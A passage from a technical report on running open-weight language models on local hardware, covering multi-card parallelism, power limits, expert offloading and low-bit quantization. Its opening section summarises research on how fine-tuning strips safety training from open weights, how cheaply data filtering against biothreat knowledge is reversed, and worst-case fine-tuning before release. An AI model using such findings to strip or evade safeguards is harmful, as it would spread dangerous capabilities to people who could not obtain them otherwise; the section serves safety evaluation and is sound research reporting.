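The cost of modifying a model is less of a barrier than the table suggests, because one capable person or group can modify it and share the result through the same channels as any other conversion. Only those making the first modified copy need the terabyte of memory or the rented cluster. Everyone else needs only enough hardware to run a quantized version, which is much less. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site held more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. This count gives little indication of how capable the models are, and many are probably versions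 of the same few originals.

A safeguard for open weights has to withstand the best-equipped person who tries to remove it, because anyone who succeeds can share the modified model with people who couldn't have removed the safeguard themselves.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Developers can build resistance to tampering into the last stage of training. Some simulate attempts to modify the model and train it to stay safe despite them. Others use circuit breaking, which trains the model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics.

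These methods have done badly in tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier work and found that several hundred training steps or fewer consistently undid them. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with such defences added, and found the defences largely unsuccessful. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking stopped working soon after they began fine-tuning on harmless text, so someone adapting a model to their work can remove a safeguard without meaning to.

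O'Brien and colleagues suggest that training at this stage rarely changes what a model knows. It adds new behaviour that masks the knowledge, which is still there if that behaviour is lost.

### Filtering the training data

If so, keeping the knowledge out from the start would be a more durable safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter checked each document for terms from a list related to biological threats. The strict version removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training.

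The filtered models scored at chance when they judged possible answers to questions about biological threats one at a time, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the older defences withstood.

The 305 million tokens are still only about one 1,800th of the 550 billion on which the models were trained. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in rented computing. The true cost may be higher, because O'Brien and colleagues showed that the models resisted up to 305 million tokens, not that they had fully recovered the knowledge by then.

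O'Brien and colleagues concede that the computing is cheap but argue that suitable text is scarcer. Their fairly harmless test material and its questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would require more expertise. This scarcity is the best argument for filtering, although a group that assembled such a collection would need to do so only once and could then share the resulting model.

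A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information in its prompt, for example from a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. Filtering also seems to work for specific knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse. It probably does not work well against cyberattacks, because they draw on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

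Later studies have made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Restoring the knowledge in their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, took 13 times as many tokens as restoring it after a leading method had erased it from a finished model.

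*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further and used some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered one at predicting such text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew with size, from 3 times for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest. But 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the original training text, and a card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second could process them in a little over two minutes. On medical questions, the model stayed behind the one that was only filtered beyond that point. Nobody has yet shown how the method works on a model large enough to be dangerous.

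The least encouraging result comes from protein models, which are usually open-weight. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. As intended, the models got worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed on others. Further training on the missing proteins then restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, cost $47 to $79, and used less than half a percent of the computing needed for the original training.

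The amount of training needed to restore performance rose steeply with model size in that study, so larger models may be better protected. Maiwald and colleagues found that it also rose as a share of the original training, whereas Rathi and Radford found the opposite. However, Maiwald and colleagues trained every model size on the same amount of data. This matters for release decisions because developers sometimes cite filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model, as the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) points out.

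### Worst-case testing before release

A developer can also assume that every safeguard will fail and ask how much harm the model could do. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

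The strengthened model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one test but scored lower on the others, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored slightly higher than the best open-weight models of the time on some tests and matched them on others. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little to existing risks, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

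The work also suggests that halving the training data on a subject is a much weaker filter than removing nearly every document that mentions it. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way.

Wallace and colleagues did not strengthen the rival open models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. A more serious problem is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If developers ask only whether their model goes far beyond those already available, many small steps can add up to a large one without any release failing the test. The result also reflects the methods of mid-2025. People can still apply better methods to the same weights, and OpenAI can't withdraw the copies.

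## 2024: Large dense models and machines with several graphics cards

In 2023 and 2024, the best open-weight models became too large for the graphics cards people had at home. Meta released two dense model families, Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 with up to 405 billion a year later. The largest gaming cards, Nvidia's RTX 3090 and RTX 4090, had 24 GB of memory, too little for even a 4-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter model.

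*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions needed to work out how many cards each model needs. The 70B model has 80 layers and the 405B model has 126. Each layer has 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, so the KV cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token for the 70B model and 516,096 for the 405B model. The table assumes 4.5 bits per weight and leaves 2 GB of each 24 GB card for working memory.

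| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 39 GB | 228 GB |
| With 8,192 tokens of context | 42 GB, 2 cards | 232 GB, 11 cards |
| With 32,768 tokens | 50 GB, 3 cards | 245 GB, 12 cards |
| With 131,072 tokens (the maximum) | 82 GB, 4 cards | 295 GB, 14 cards |

Two cards were therefore enough to run the 70B model with short texts, although many 4-bit files are somewhat larger than this and fit tightly. Almost no one could run the 405B model at home. Eleven RTX 3090s have a combined power rating of 3,850 W and could generate at most 4 tokens per second if they worked in turn.

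In practice, people ran the 405B model on servers. The vLLM team (2024) recommended running an 8-bit version on eight 80 GB processors, or the original 16-bit weights on sixteen. Nvidia fitted a 4-bit version on two of its H200 processors, which have 141 GB of memory each.

### Splitting a model across cards

Pipeline parallelism, which Petals uses over the internet, also works inside one computer. With Llama 3.1 70B on two RTX 3090s, each token takes these steps:

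1. Card A, which holds layers 1 to 40, reads its 20 GB of weights in about 21 milliseconds while card B waits.
2. Card A sends card B a list of 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB.
3. Card B reads the weights of layers 41 to 80 in another 21 milliseconds, and the software picks the token.

The total is 42 milliseconds per token, or 24 tokens per second, the same as on a single card with enough memory and the same bandwidth. With four cards, each would take half as long, but the token would pass through twice as many of them. Pipeline parallelism therefore adds capacity without making the model faster for a single user.

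Tensor parallelism gives every card a share of every layer, so that all the cards read at once. On two cards, each layer works like this:

1. Each card computes attention for half of the heads and gets a partial result of 8,192 numbers.
2. The cards exchange their partial results and add them up, an operation called an all-reduce.
3. Each card runs half of the layer's remaining part, the feed-forward network.
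4. The cards exchange and add their results again before starting the next layer.

*A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) explains that the shorter delay requires these two exchanges per layer. Llama 3.1 70B needs 160 of them for every token. The table is for RTX 3090s with 16 GB/s links and adds an assumed fixed delay of 20 microseconds per exchange. The speeds are upper limits for a short context.

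| | 2 cards, pipeline | 2 cards, tensor | 4 cards, pipeline | 4 cards, tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 48 GB | 48 GB | 96 GB | 96 GB |
| Speed for one user | 24 tokens/s | 41 tokens/s | 24 tokens/s | 72 tokens/s |
| Cards busy at once for one user | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total throughput with many users | up to 2 times | under 2 times | up to 4 times | under 4 times |
| Transfers or exchanges per token | 1 | 160 | 3 | 160 |
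| Data a card sends per token | 16 KB | 2.6 MB | 16 KB | 3.9 MB |

The throughput row compares each machine with one sufficiently large card. A pipeline gains throughput by working on several groups of requests at once. While card B finishes one group's tokens, card A starts on the next group's. Tensor parallelism keeps all the cards busy even with a single request, but the exchanges between cards reduce the gain.

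Slow links can eliminate that gain. The vLLM team ran the 405B model on two servers with eight H100s each. Over an ordinary network, splitting every layer across all sixteen processors was 6.6 times slower than using tensor parallelism inside each server and a pipeline between the two. Over a fast InfiniBand network, the two arrangements performed about equally.

Small models benefit little from tensor parallelism because each card has too little work between data exchanges. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026), eight data-centre processors running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced only 12 to 30% more tokens in total than one processor did. With the 70B version, eight produced 2.5 times as many as one. Someone serving many requests for a small model on several cards does better to run a separate copy on each card.

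A pipeline also suits mismatched hardware. It can give more layers to a card with more memory, and it works with three cards as easily as with four. Tensor parallelism usually needs identical cards in a number that divides the attention heads evenly. For example, eight key-value heads can be split evenly across two, four or eight cards, but not three.

### Slots, power and heat

A typical desktop processor provides 16 PCIe lanes for graphics cards. Two cards can use eight lanes each if the motherboard can split them, which gives each card about 16 GB/s in each direction on PCIe 4.0. Four cards usually require a workstation or server board, or adapters that leave some cards with four lanes.

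The number of lanes hardly affects pipeline parallelism, because sending 16 KB over eight lanes takes about a microsecond. Having fewer lanes slows tensor parallelism mainly during prefill, when the cards exchange results for every token of the prompt. With a 4,096-token prompt, each of two cards sends 10.7 GB, which takes 0.7 seconds over eight lanes and 1.3 seconds over four.

Data-centre processors avoid this bottleneck with NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between processors, which carries about 450 GB/s in each direction on an H100. The RTX 3090 was the last high-end gaming card with an NVLink connector, which can join only two cards. The RTX 4090, the RTX 5090 and the 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 have no NVLink connector.

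Household power also limits how many cards a machine can run. A common North American household circuit supplies 15 amps at 120 volts, or 1,800 W, and electricians plan for about 1,440 W of continuous load. Four RTX 3090s are rated at 1,400 W together, which leaves about 40 W for the processor, the fans and losses in the power supply. Two RTX 5090s, rated at 1,150 W together, just fit within the limit. A 16-amp circuit at 230 volts, common in Europe, supplies 3,680 W.

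Actual consumption is often below the rating. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) measured a much smaller card, the 16 GB RTX 4060 Ti, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The card averaged 63 to 130 W while working and peaked at 140 W. The study sampled power only twice a second, so it would have missed the very short spikes that a power supply must also handle. With a model loaded but idle, the card used 12 to 26 W, which adds up in an always-on machine with four cards.

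Owners can also lower a card's power limit, which slows decoding only slightly because the card mostly waits for memory. Zähl and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adjusting clock speeds to each stage saved up to 42% of the energy with a negligible delay. A pipeline also limits power draw for a lone user, because only one card works at a time.

Nearly all this power ends up as heat. A machine that draws 1,400 W warms a room about as much as a portable electric heater, and its fans have to run fast enough to remove the heat. Most gaming cards are also two to four slots wide and blow warm air into the case, where it reaches the next card. Many owners of four-card machines therefore use open frames and keep the machines away from their workspaces.

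### The choice of card in December 2026

Cards with more memory have made some of these machines unnecessary. The speeds below are upper limits for the 17.8 GB version of Qwen 3.8 27B with a short context.

| Card | Memory | Bandwidth | Rated power | Price | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3090, used | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 350 W | $1,499 new in 2020 | 53 tokens/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W | $1,999 at launch in 2025 | 101 tokens/s |
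| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 600 W | $8,900 in April 2026 | 101 tokens/s |
| AMD Radeon RX 9070 XT | 16 GB | 640 GB/s | 304 W | $599 in April 2026 | does not fit |
| Intel Arc Pro B70 | 32 GB | 608 GB/s | 230 W | $949 in April 2026 | 34 tokens/s |

Launch prices are a poor guide to what these cards cost now, partly because memory became more expensive in 2026. Of the three cards with April prices, Intel's cost the least per gigabyte of memory, at about $30, compared with $37 for AMD's and $93 for the RTX PRO 6000. A used RTX 3090 bought for about $710 would match the Intel card's April price per gigabyte, and it has about 50% more bandwidth. But it uses more power and, at up to six years old, may not last much longer.

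For 96 GB, a buyer could choose four RTX 3090s, three RTX 5090s, three Arc Pro B70s or one RTX PRO 6000. The three Intel cards cost $2,847 at April prices, less than a third as much as the RTX PRO 6000, and are rated at 690 W together. But as a pipeline they could run a 4-bit 70B model at only about 15 tokens per second, compared with 45 on the RTX PRO 6000. The RTX PRO 6000 also needs only one slot and avoids splitting the model between cards.

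The April prices come from *Personal AI, On Personal Devices* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026). They developed OpenJarvis, software for personal assistants that run on local models, and compared seven machines, including four with unified memory. All seven ran 8-bit models for one user, with a prompt of about 32,000 tokens and an answer of about 4,000.

| Machine | Memory | Price | Gemma 4 26B (4B active) | Another listed model |
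|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon RX 9070 XT | 16 GB | $599 | not listed | Qwen3.5 9B, 50.5 tokens/s |
| Arc Pro B70 | 32 GB | $949 | 103 tokens/s | Qwen3.5 27B, 16.6 tokens/s |
| Mac Mini M4 | 24 GB | $999 | not listed | Qwen3.5 9B, 9.5 tokens/s |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | $1,999 | 43.5 tokens/s | Qwen3.5 27B, 7.0 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio M4 Max | 128 GB | $3,499 | 104 tokens/s | Qwen3.5 122B, 45.2 tokens/s |
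| DGX Spark | 128 GB | $4,699 | 46.3 tokens/s | Qwen3.5 122B, 20.1 tokens/s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | $8,900 | 304 tokens/s | Qwen3.5 35B (3B active), 386 tokens/s |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the times as medians from benchmark runs, but at least some of the figures look calculated. On the Arc card, prefill took 1.8, 4.0 and 12.1 seconds for models with 4, 9 and 27 billion active parameters, so the times are almost exactly proportional to the parameter counts. The energy figures work out to a draw of 184 W for all three models, 80% of the card's rated power. Real measurements would vary more. The 8-bit Qwen3.5 122B would also leave very little free memory on a 128 GB machine. The speeds are therefore safer to use as estimates for comparing machines than as predictions of what an owner will see.

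### Models that fit on one card

Fewer cards are needed mainly because models of about 30 billion parameters have become much more capable. One of them, Muse Glimmer, came out on 10 August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta made this dense model by distillation, training it to imitate the larger Muse Spark.

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* offers a 16.8 GB file for 24 GB cards and a 19.7 GB file for 32 GB cards. Meta reports that the smaller file loses 1.0% of the original model's accuracy and the larger one loses 0.2%, averaged over 15 benchmarks. The 16-bit version runs on a single H100, according to LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026).

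Muse Glimmer needs little memory for long texts because it has only two key-value heads and only 13 of its 52 layers attend to the whole text. The other layers attend to at most the previous 2,048 tokens. A context of 131,072 tokens takes about 1.8 GB, compared with 8.6 GB for Qwen 3.8 27B and 43 GB for Llama 3.1 70B. A 24 GB card can therefore hold the smaller file, that full context, the 1.4 GB image-reading component and a 1.6 GB drafting model, which together take 21.6 GB.

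The drafting model proposes 16 tokens at a time for speculative decoding. In Meta's measurements, it raised the average speed on an RTX 5090 from 74.9 to 233.4 tokens per second over a varied set of prompts. Apple's M5 Max gained less, going from 26.6 to 50.2 tokens per second, probably because it has less spare arithmetic capacity for checking drafts.

Qwen 3.8 27B is better at programming than Muse Glimmer. Qwen reports that the model scores 10.5 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, and 73.0 against 51.7 on a test of command-line work. Its 4-bit version uses about 20 GB with 32,768 tokens of context, so it fits on a 24 GB card, but 65,536 tokens leave almost no memory free.

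Unsloth lists the RTX 5080 among the cards that can run the 4-bit Qwen model, but the model needs 17 to 19 GB and the card has 16 GB. One of bartowski's 3-bit files, at 13.9 GB, would fit on a 16 GB card with a short context.

A second card is still useful for higher precision and longer texts. Two 24 GB cards can hold the 8-bit Qwen model with 131,072 tokens of context, which together take about 38 GB. For large MoE models, adding system RAM is often a cheaper way to get enough capacity than adding graphics cards.

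### Larger models on a single card

*Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, May 2026) measured performance when a model is too large for a single card. It covered six Nvidia graphics processors and six Apple computers, though only the more powerful ones ran the large models. The table shows decoding speeds in tokens per second, with 4-bit weights unless stated otherwise.

| Model | RTX 5090, all in VRAM | RTX 5090, partly in ordinary memory | M3 Ultra, 96 GB | M4 Pro, 64 GB |
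|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 30B MoE | 151.3 (6-bit) | not needed | 55.0 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, dense | 46.5 (3-bit) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, MoE | 76.1 (2-bit) | 4.7 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

Keeping a quarter of the 70B model in ordinary memory made it about 20 times slower than the 3-bit version. Javat and Kazakov attribute the slowdown to the PCIe link, but llama.cpp normally runs the layers kept in ordinary memory on the CPU, so their weights don't have to cross the link. At 2.3 tokens per second, the machine was reading those weights at only about 25 GB/s, well below the usual memory bandwidth of a modern desktop. A better-configured computer would probably be faster, but still far slower than a card that holds the whole model.

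They did not test a second card, the obvious alternative. Two RTX 5090s can hold the whole 4-bit 70B model, and a simple pipeline would have a ceiling of over 40 tokens per second. The owner would get nearly the speed of the 3-bit version without its loss of precision, but would have to buy another card and supply up to 575 W more power.

The Macs ran the 4-bit models without offloading. On the dense model, their speeds roughly followed their memory bandwidth. On the 80B MoE model, the M4 Pro slightly beat the M3 Ultra, which has three times its bandwidth. Javat and Kazakov suspect that delays between the M3 Ultra's two joined chips are the cause, but did not test this. All their prompts had fewer than 500 tokens, so they did not test long documents, where the Nvidia card's faster arithmetic would help most.

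Their most striking energy result is doubtful. They report that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the M3 Ultra produced up to 23 times as many tokens per joule as the RTX 5090, while running at 155 tokens per second compared with the RTX 5090's 265. Even if the RTX 5090 drew its full 575 W, this would mean the M3 Ultra used only about 15 W. Apple's measuring tool may have missed some of the chip's consumption.

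Software also affected which models the Nvidia card could run and how quickly it responded. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM did not yet support GLM-4.7-Flash, so Javat and Kazakov had to use llama.cpp without NVFP4. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the older RTX 4090 took 8 milliseconds to produce its first token and the RTX 5090 took 18. They attribute the longer delay to immature software for the newer card.

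## 2025: DeepSeek and the turn to sparse models

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that rivalled o1, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time. Many people wanted to run it themselves. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen et al., 2025) gives two likely reasons: DeepSeek's own service was often overloaded, and some organizations had to keep their data private. But R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB at 8 bits each, the precision at which DeepSeek released them, and a standard server with eight 80 GB processors has only 640 GB.

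R1 is an MoE model with 37 billion active parameters, so the computer reads only a fraction of its weights for each token. At 4.5 bits per weight, R1 takes 377 GB, of which the computer reads 21 GB per token. The dense Llama 3.1 70B takes 39 GB, and the computer reads all of it for every token. R1 made large amounts of ordinary memory, previously of little use for running models, worth having. That memory costs far less per gigabyte than VRAM, but a dense model big enough to fill it would have been unbearably slow.

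### Expert offloading

R1's parameters fall into two groups. About 17 billion belong to attention and other parts that every token uses, including one shared expert in each MoE layer. The other 654 billion belong to the routed experts, which the model chooses among. Each of the 58 MoE layers has 256 of them and uses 8 per token:

active parameters = 17 billion + 654 billion × 8 / 256 ≈ 37 billion

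At 4.5 bits, the first group takes under 10 GB and fits on a gaming card. The routed experts take 368 GB and go in ordinary memory. For each new token, an MoE layer then works like this:

1. The graphics card computes attention, using the KV cache in its own memory.
2. A small network called the router, also on the card, scores the 256 experts and picks eight.
3. The card sends the CPU the token's current list of 7,168 numbers, or 14 KB.
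4. The CPU reads the eight experts from ordinary memory, about 200 MB, and does their calculations. Meanwhile, the card runs the shared expert.
5. The CPU sends back a list of the same length. The card adds up the results and starts the next layer.

Earlier offloading programs copied the chosen experts to the card instead. For R1, that means moving 11.5 GB per token, which takes 0.36 seconds at 32 GB/s and limits the speed to under 3 tokens per second. *Fiddler* (2024) introduced a method that leaves the experts in system memory and sends the token's activations to the CPU. In Mixtral 8x7B, its example MoE model, an expert takes 352 MB at 16 bits, while one token's activations take 8 KB. The CPU is much slower at arithmetic than the card, but a single token needs little arithmetic.

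llama.cpp users can get the same division with an option that assigns every expert to the CPU by name, which Unsloth included in its instructions for a later version of R1. The program originally moved only whole layers, attention included. This may be why Javat and Kazakov's RTX 5090 managed only 4.7 tokens per second with an 80-billion-parameter MoE model partly in ordinary memory. That model has 3 billion active parameters, so even a desktop's memory should allow about ten times that speed.

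The table gives maximum decoding speeds at 4.5 bits per weight with a short context. It assumes that R1's other weights are on a card with a bandwidth of 1,000 GB/s, and that the card and the CPU work in turn.

| Machine | Memory bandwidth | Llama 3.1 70B, all in ordinary memory | DeepSeek-R1, experts in ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, 2 channels of DDR5-5600 | 90 GB/s | 2.3 tokens/s | 7 tokens/s |
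| Server, one CPU with 8 channels | 220 GB/s (measured) | 5.6 tokens/s | 16 tokens/s |
| Server, two CPUs with 16 channels | 440 GB/s (measured) | 11 tokens/s | 28 tokens/s |

A memory channel is a separate path between the CPU and its memory, so bandwidth grows with the number of channels. Servers also have more memory slots. The desktop's ceiling for R1 is only theoretical at this precision, because ordinary desktops hold at most 192 to 256 GB of memory, which is too little for the model.

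### KTransformers

In February 2025, a team from Tsinghua University and the company Approaching.AI released a version of KTransformers, their program for expert offloading, that could run the full R1. TechNode's *Tsinghua University's KTransformers enables full-powered DeepSeek-R1 with low-cost graphics card* (2025) reports speeds of up to 14 tokens per second for writing and 286 for reading the prompt, with a single 24 GB RTX 4090D. The machine also needed several hundred gigabytes of ordinary memory. Unsloth reported the same 14 tokens per second for one user with a much smaller version of R1 on two H100s, which cost far more than a 4090D and a server with that much memory.

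The first versions could handle only short texts. According to a copy of the project's change log on Ecosyste.ms, the limit on a 24 GB card rose from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens in February and to 139,000 in March. R1's design makes this possible by compressing each token's keys and values into 576 numbers per layer, or about 70 KB over 61 layers. At 139,000 tokens, the cache takes just under 10 GB.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *KTransformers*, explain why earlier software was slow. Their server had two Intel Xeon CPUs, each with 36 cores and 1 TB of memory. With an A100 and 16-bit weights, the existing method wrote 4.68 tokens per second on DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1. They found three main causes:

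- Fiddler's software started over 7,000 small operations on the card for each token, at about 16 microseconds each. llama.cpp needed about 3,000, at 5 microseconds each. KTransformers bundles them all into one.
- The second CPU hardly helped. Each CPU could read its own memory at 220 GB/s but the other's at only 125 GB/s, so using both shortened the time per layer by just 16%. KTransformers splits the experts so that each CPU reads only from its own memory.
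- The CPU and the card spent much of their time waiting for each other.

Fixing the first two problems and using faster CPU code raised the speed to 5.87 tokens per second. To address the third, Chen and colleagues delayed some of the experts, so that the CPU works on them while the card computes the next layer's attention, and their results are added one layer late. This raised the speed by another third, to about 7.8 tokens per second. At 16 bits, the CPUs have to read 41 GB of experts per token, so memory bandwidth would limit the speed to 10.8 tokens per second even if nothing else took any time.

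Postponing experts changes the model's calculations, but apparently not by much. Postponing six of the eight experts in the 4-bit version lowered the average score on a broad set of tests by 0.5%. Leaving those six out altogether lowered it by 13.3%.

The CPU still limits speed. *RapidMoE* (2026) finds that the GPU is busy only 10 to 20% of the time, even when it holds half the experts each token uses. Extra memory channels therefore help such a machine more than a faster GPU would.

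### Why long prompts remain slow

Sparsity helps much less with reading a prompt than with writing an answer. If tokens choose their experts evenly, a 100-token prompt uses about 96% of R1's experts, so the CPU has to read nearly all 368 GB. With thousands of tokens, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A 32,000-token prompt requires about 1.3 quadrillion operations in the routed experts alone. The fastest routine in Chen and colleagues' tests performed 21.3 trillion operations per second, four times as many as the standard software but far fewer than a good graphics card. At TechNode's 286 tokens per second, a user who submitted that prompt would wait nearly two minutes for the first word of the answer.

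For long prompts, copying the experts to the card makes sense again, because each copy is used for many tokens. Sending all 368 GB over a 32 GB/s link takes 11.5 seconds, regardless of prompt length. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU–GPU Hybrid Design* streams the experts to consumer cards and reports 1,200 tokens per second, which cuts the wait for a 32,000-token prompt to about 27 seconds. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) copies only the experts that many tokens use and leaves the rest to the CPU. Copying too many shifts the bottleneck to the card's side.

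### Mixed low-bit quantization

Another way to run R1 was to shrink the experts until the whole model fitted on a smaller machine. A week after its release, Unsloth's *Run DeepSeek R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* (2025) offered four versions of 131 to 212 GB. These sizes appear to be in binary gigabytes, which would make them 141 to 228 GB in the decimal units used for other files in this report.

Unsloth's method gives each part of the model a different precision. The smallest version stores most of the experts, which make up about 88% of the weights, at roughly 1.6 bits. Attention, the shared experts and the first three layers, which have no routed experts, keep 4 to 6 bits. The router stays at 32 bits, since an error there could send a token to the wrong experts. Unsloth found that the "down" matrix in each expert, which returns its results to the layer's normal size, was the most sensitive to rounding,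 so it gave this matrix extra bits in the first few MoE layers.

Unsloth tested the files by using each to generate a simple computer game three times and scoring the results on ten criteria. The smallest mixed version scored 6.9 out of 10. A version of about the same size with every layer at the same precision scored 0 because it repeated itself endlessly. One task is weak evidence of general quality, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

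Zhao and colleagues tested the largest of the four files more thoroughly, using nine sets of questions on mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The table gives the relative drop in average score compared with the 8-bit model.

| Version | Model | Size | Bits per weight | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 4-bit | R1 | 405 GB | 4.82 | 0.68% |
| Standard 3-bit | R1 | 320 GB | 3.81 | 1.80% |
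| Zhao and colleagues' mixed 3-bit | R1 | 302 GB | 3.59 | 0.34% |
| Unsloth's mixed 2-bit | R1 | 228 GB | 2.70 | 0.94% |
| Standard 2-bit | V3 | 245 GB | 2.91 | 8.91% |

Differences of less than 1% are probably mostly due to chance, since one of the 3-bit versions beat the 4-bit one. The drop for the standard 2-bit version is real, with V3's score on competition mathematics falling from 38 to 15. Zhao and colleagues did not test that format on R1, so the comparison with Unsloth's file isn't exact, but it supports the idea that how the bits are distributed among the weights matters more than the average number per weight. They did not test Unsloth's three smaller versions.

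### DeepSeek V4 Flash on 128 GB machines

By 2026, the same approach put a much newer model on a laptop. In April, DeepSeek released V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, soon published DwarfStar 4, a program to run the model, along with a version of the model for computers with 128 GB of memory. The file takes 86.7 GB, or 2.44 bits per weight. It is often listed as 80.8 GB, which is again in binary gigabytes.

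antirez stores two of each expert's three matrices at about 2.1 bits per weight and the sensitive down matrix at 2.6. Attention, the shared experts and the output layer get about 8.5 bits, and the router 16. nsd12, in *deepseek-v4-gguf*, a copy of antirez's download page, gives the reasoning: the experts are most of the model, but each one handles only a small share of the tokens, so errors there do less damage on average.

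The recipe saves a lot of memory but adds little speed, because most of what the computer reads for each token is the part that antirez left at high precision. It reads about 7 GB of that part and 1.8 GB of experts. On a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, the model generated 35.5 tokens per second with 4-bit experts and 36.9 with 2-bit experts.

In *DwarfStar 4*, antirez measured 26.7 tokens per second with a short prompt on an M3 Max MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, compared with a ceiling of about 45. With an 11,709-token prompt, the speed fell to 21.5, and processing the prompt took 47 seconds. The DGX Spark processed a 7,047-token prompt faster, at 344 tokens per second, but generated only 13.8 tokens per second. The model's full context of a million tokens would take about 26 GB of memory, so antirez recommends 100,000 to 300,000 tokens on a 128 GB machine.

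Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4* compares the quality of these files with that of the official weights. The last column shows how often each version ranks the same next token first.

| Version of V4 Flash | Size | Perplexity | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official weights | 156.4 GB | 4.53 | 100% |
| Unsloth, 4-bit experts | 155.1 GB | 4.53 | 96.3% |
| antirez, 2-bit experts except in the last six layers | 97.6 GB | 5.82 | 79.7% |
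| antirez, 2-bit experts | 86.7 GB | 6.08 | 78.2% |

The 2-bit version's perplexity is 34% higher than the original's. Unsloth publishes competing files, but other measurements also show increases. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash 2-bit (GB10 / DGX Spark)*, the maker's Hugging Face page for a different 2-bit version, reports a 27% increase. AtomicChat's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF* reports a 21% increase for an 85 GB version of the July update, which makes the same first choice as the original 79% of the time.

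Exact figures from different publishers can't be compared. AtomicChat measured how far the token probabilities of Unsloth's 4-bit file diverge from the original model's, and its result was about 15 times larger than Unsloth's own. The two used different text lengths and graphics cards, and AtomicChat found that changing the card alone shifted perplexity by 4 to 5%.

V4 Flash probably loses more quality at 2 bits than R1 did because its experts were trained for 4 bits. That training makes the 4-bit version almost lossless, but AtomicChat argues that it leaves no spare precision to remove. In *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF*, ox-ox found that using an importance matrix lowered the perplexity of a mixed 2- and 4-bit version by only 1.4%, which could be chance. For two of each expert's three weight matrices, the calibration records the layer's input before the router divides the tokens among the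 experts, so it shows almost nothing about which weights matter most in each expert.

None of these tests measures how much worse the 2-bit model is at actual work, because a different first choice of word is often also a good one. antirez reports using the model for serious tasks that would previously have gone to Claude or GPT, and says it works reliably with coding agents. His experience is useful, but he is the developer, and it is no substitute for benchmark scores from the 2-bit file.

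### Experts on disk

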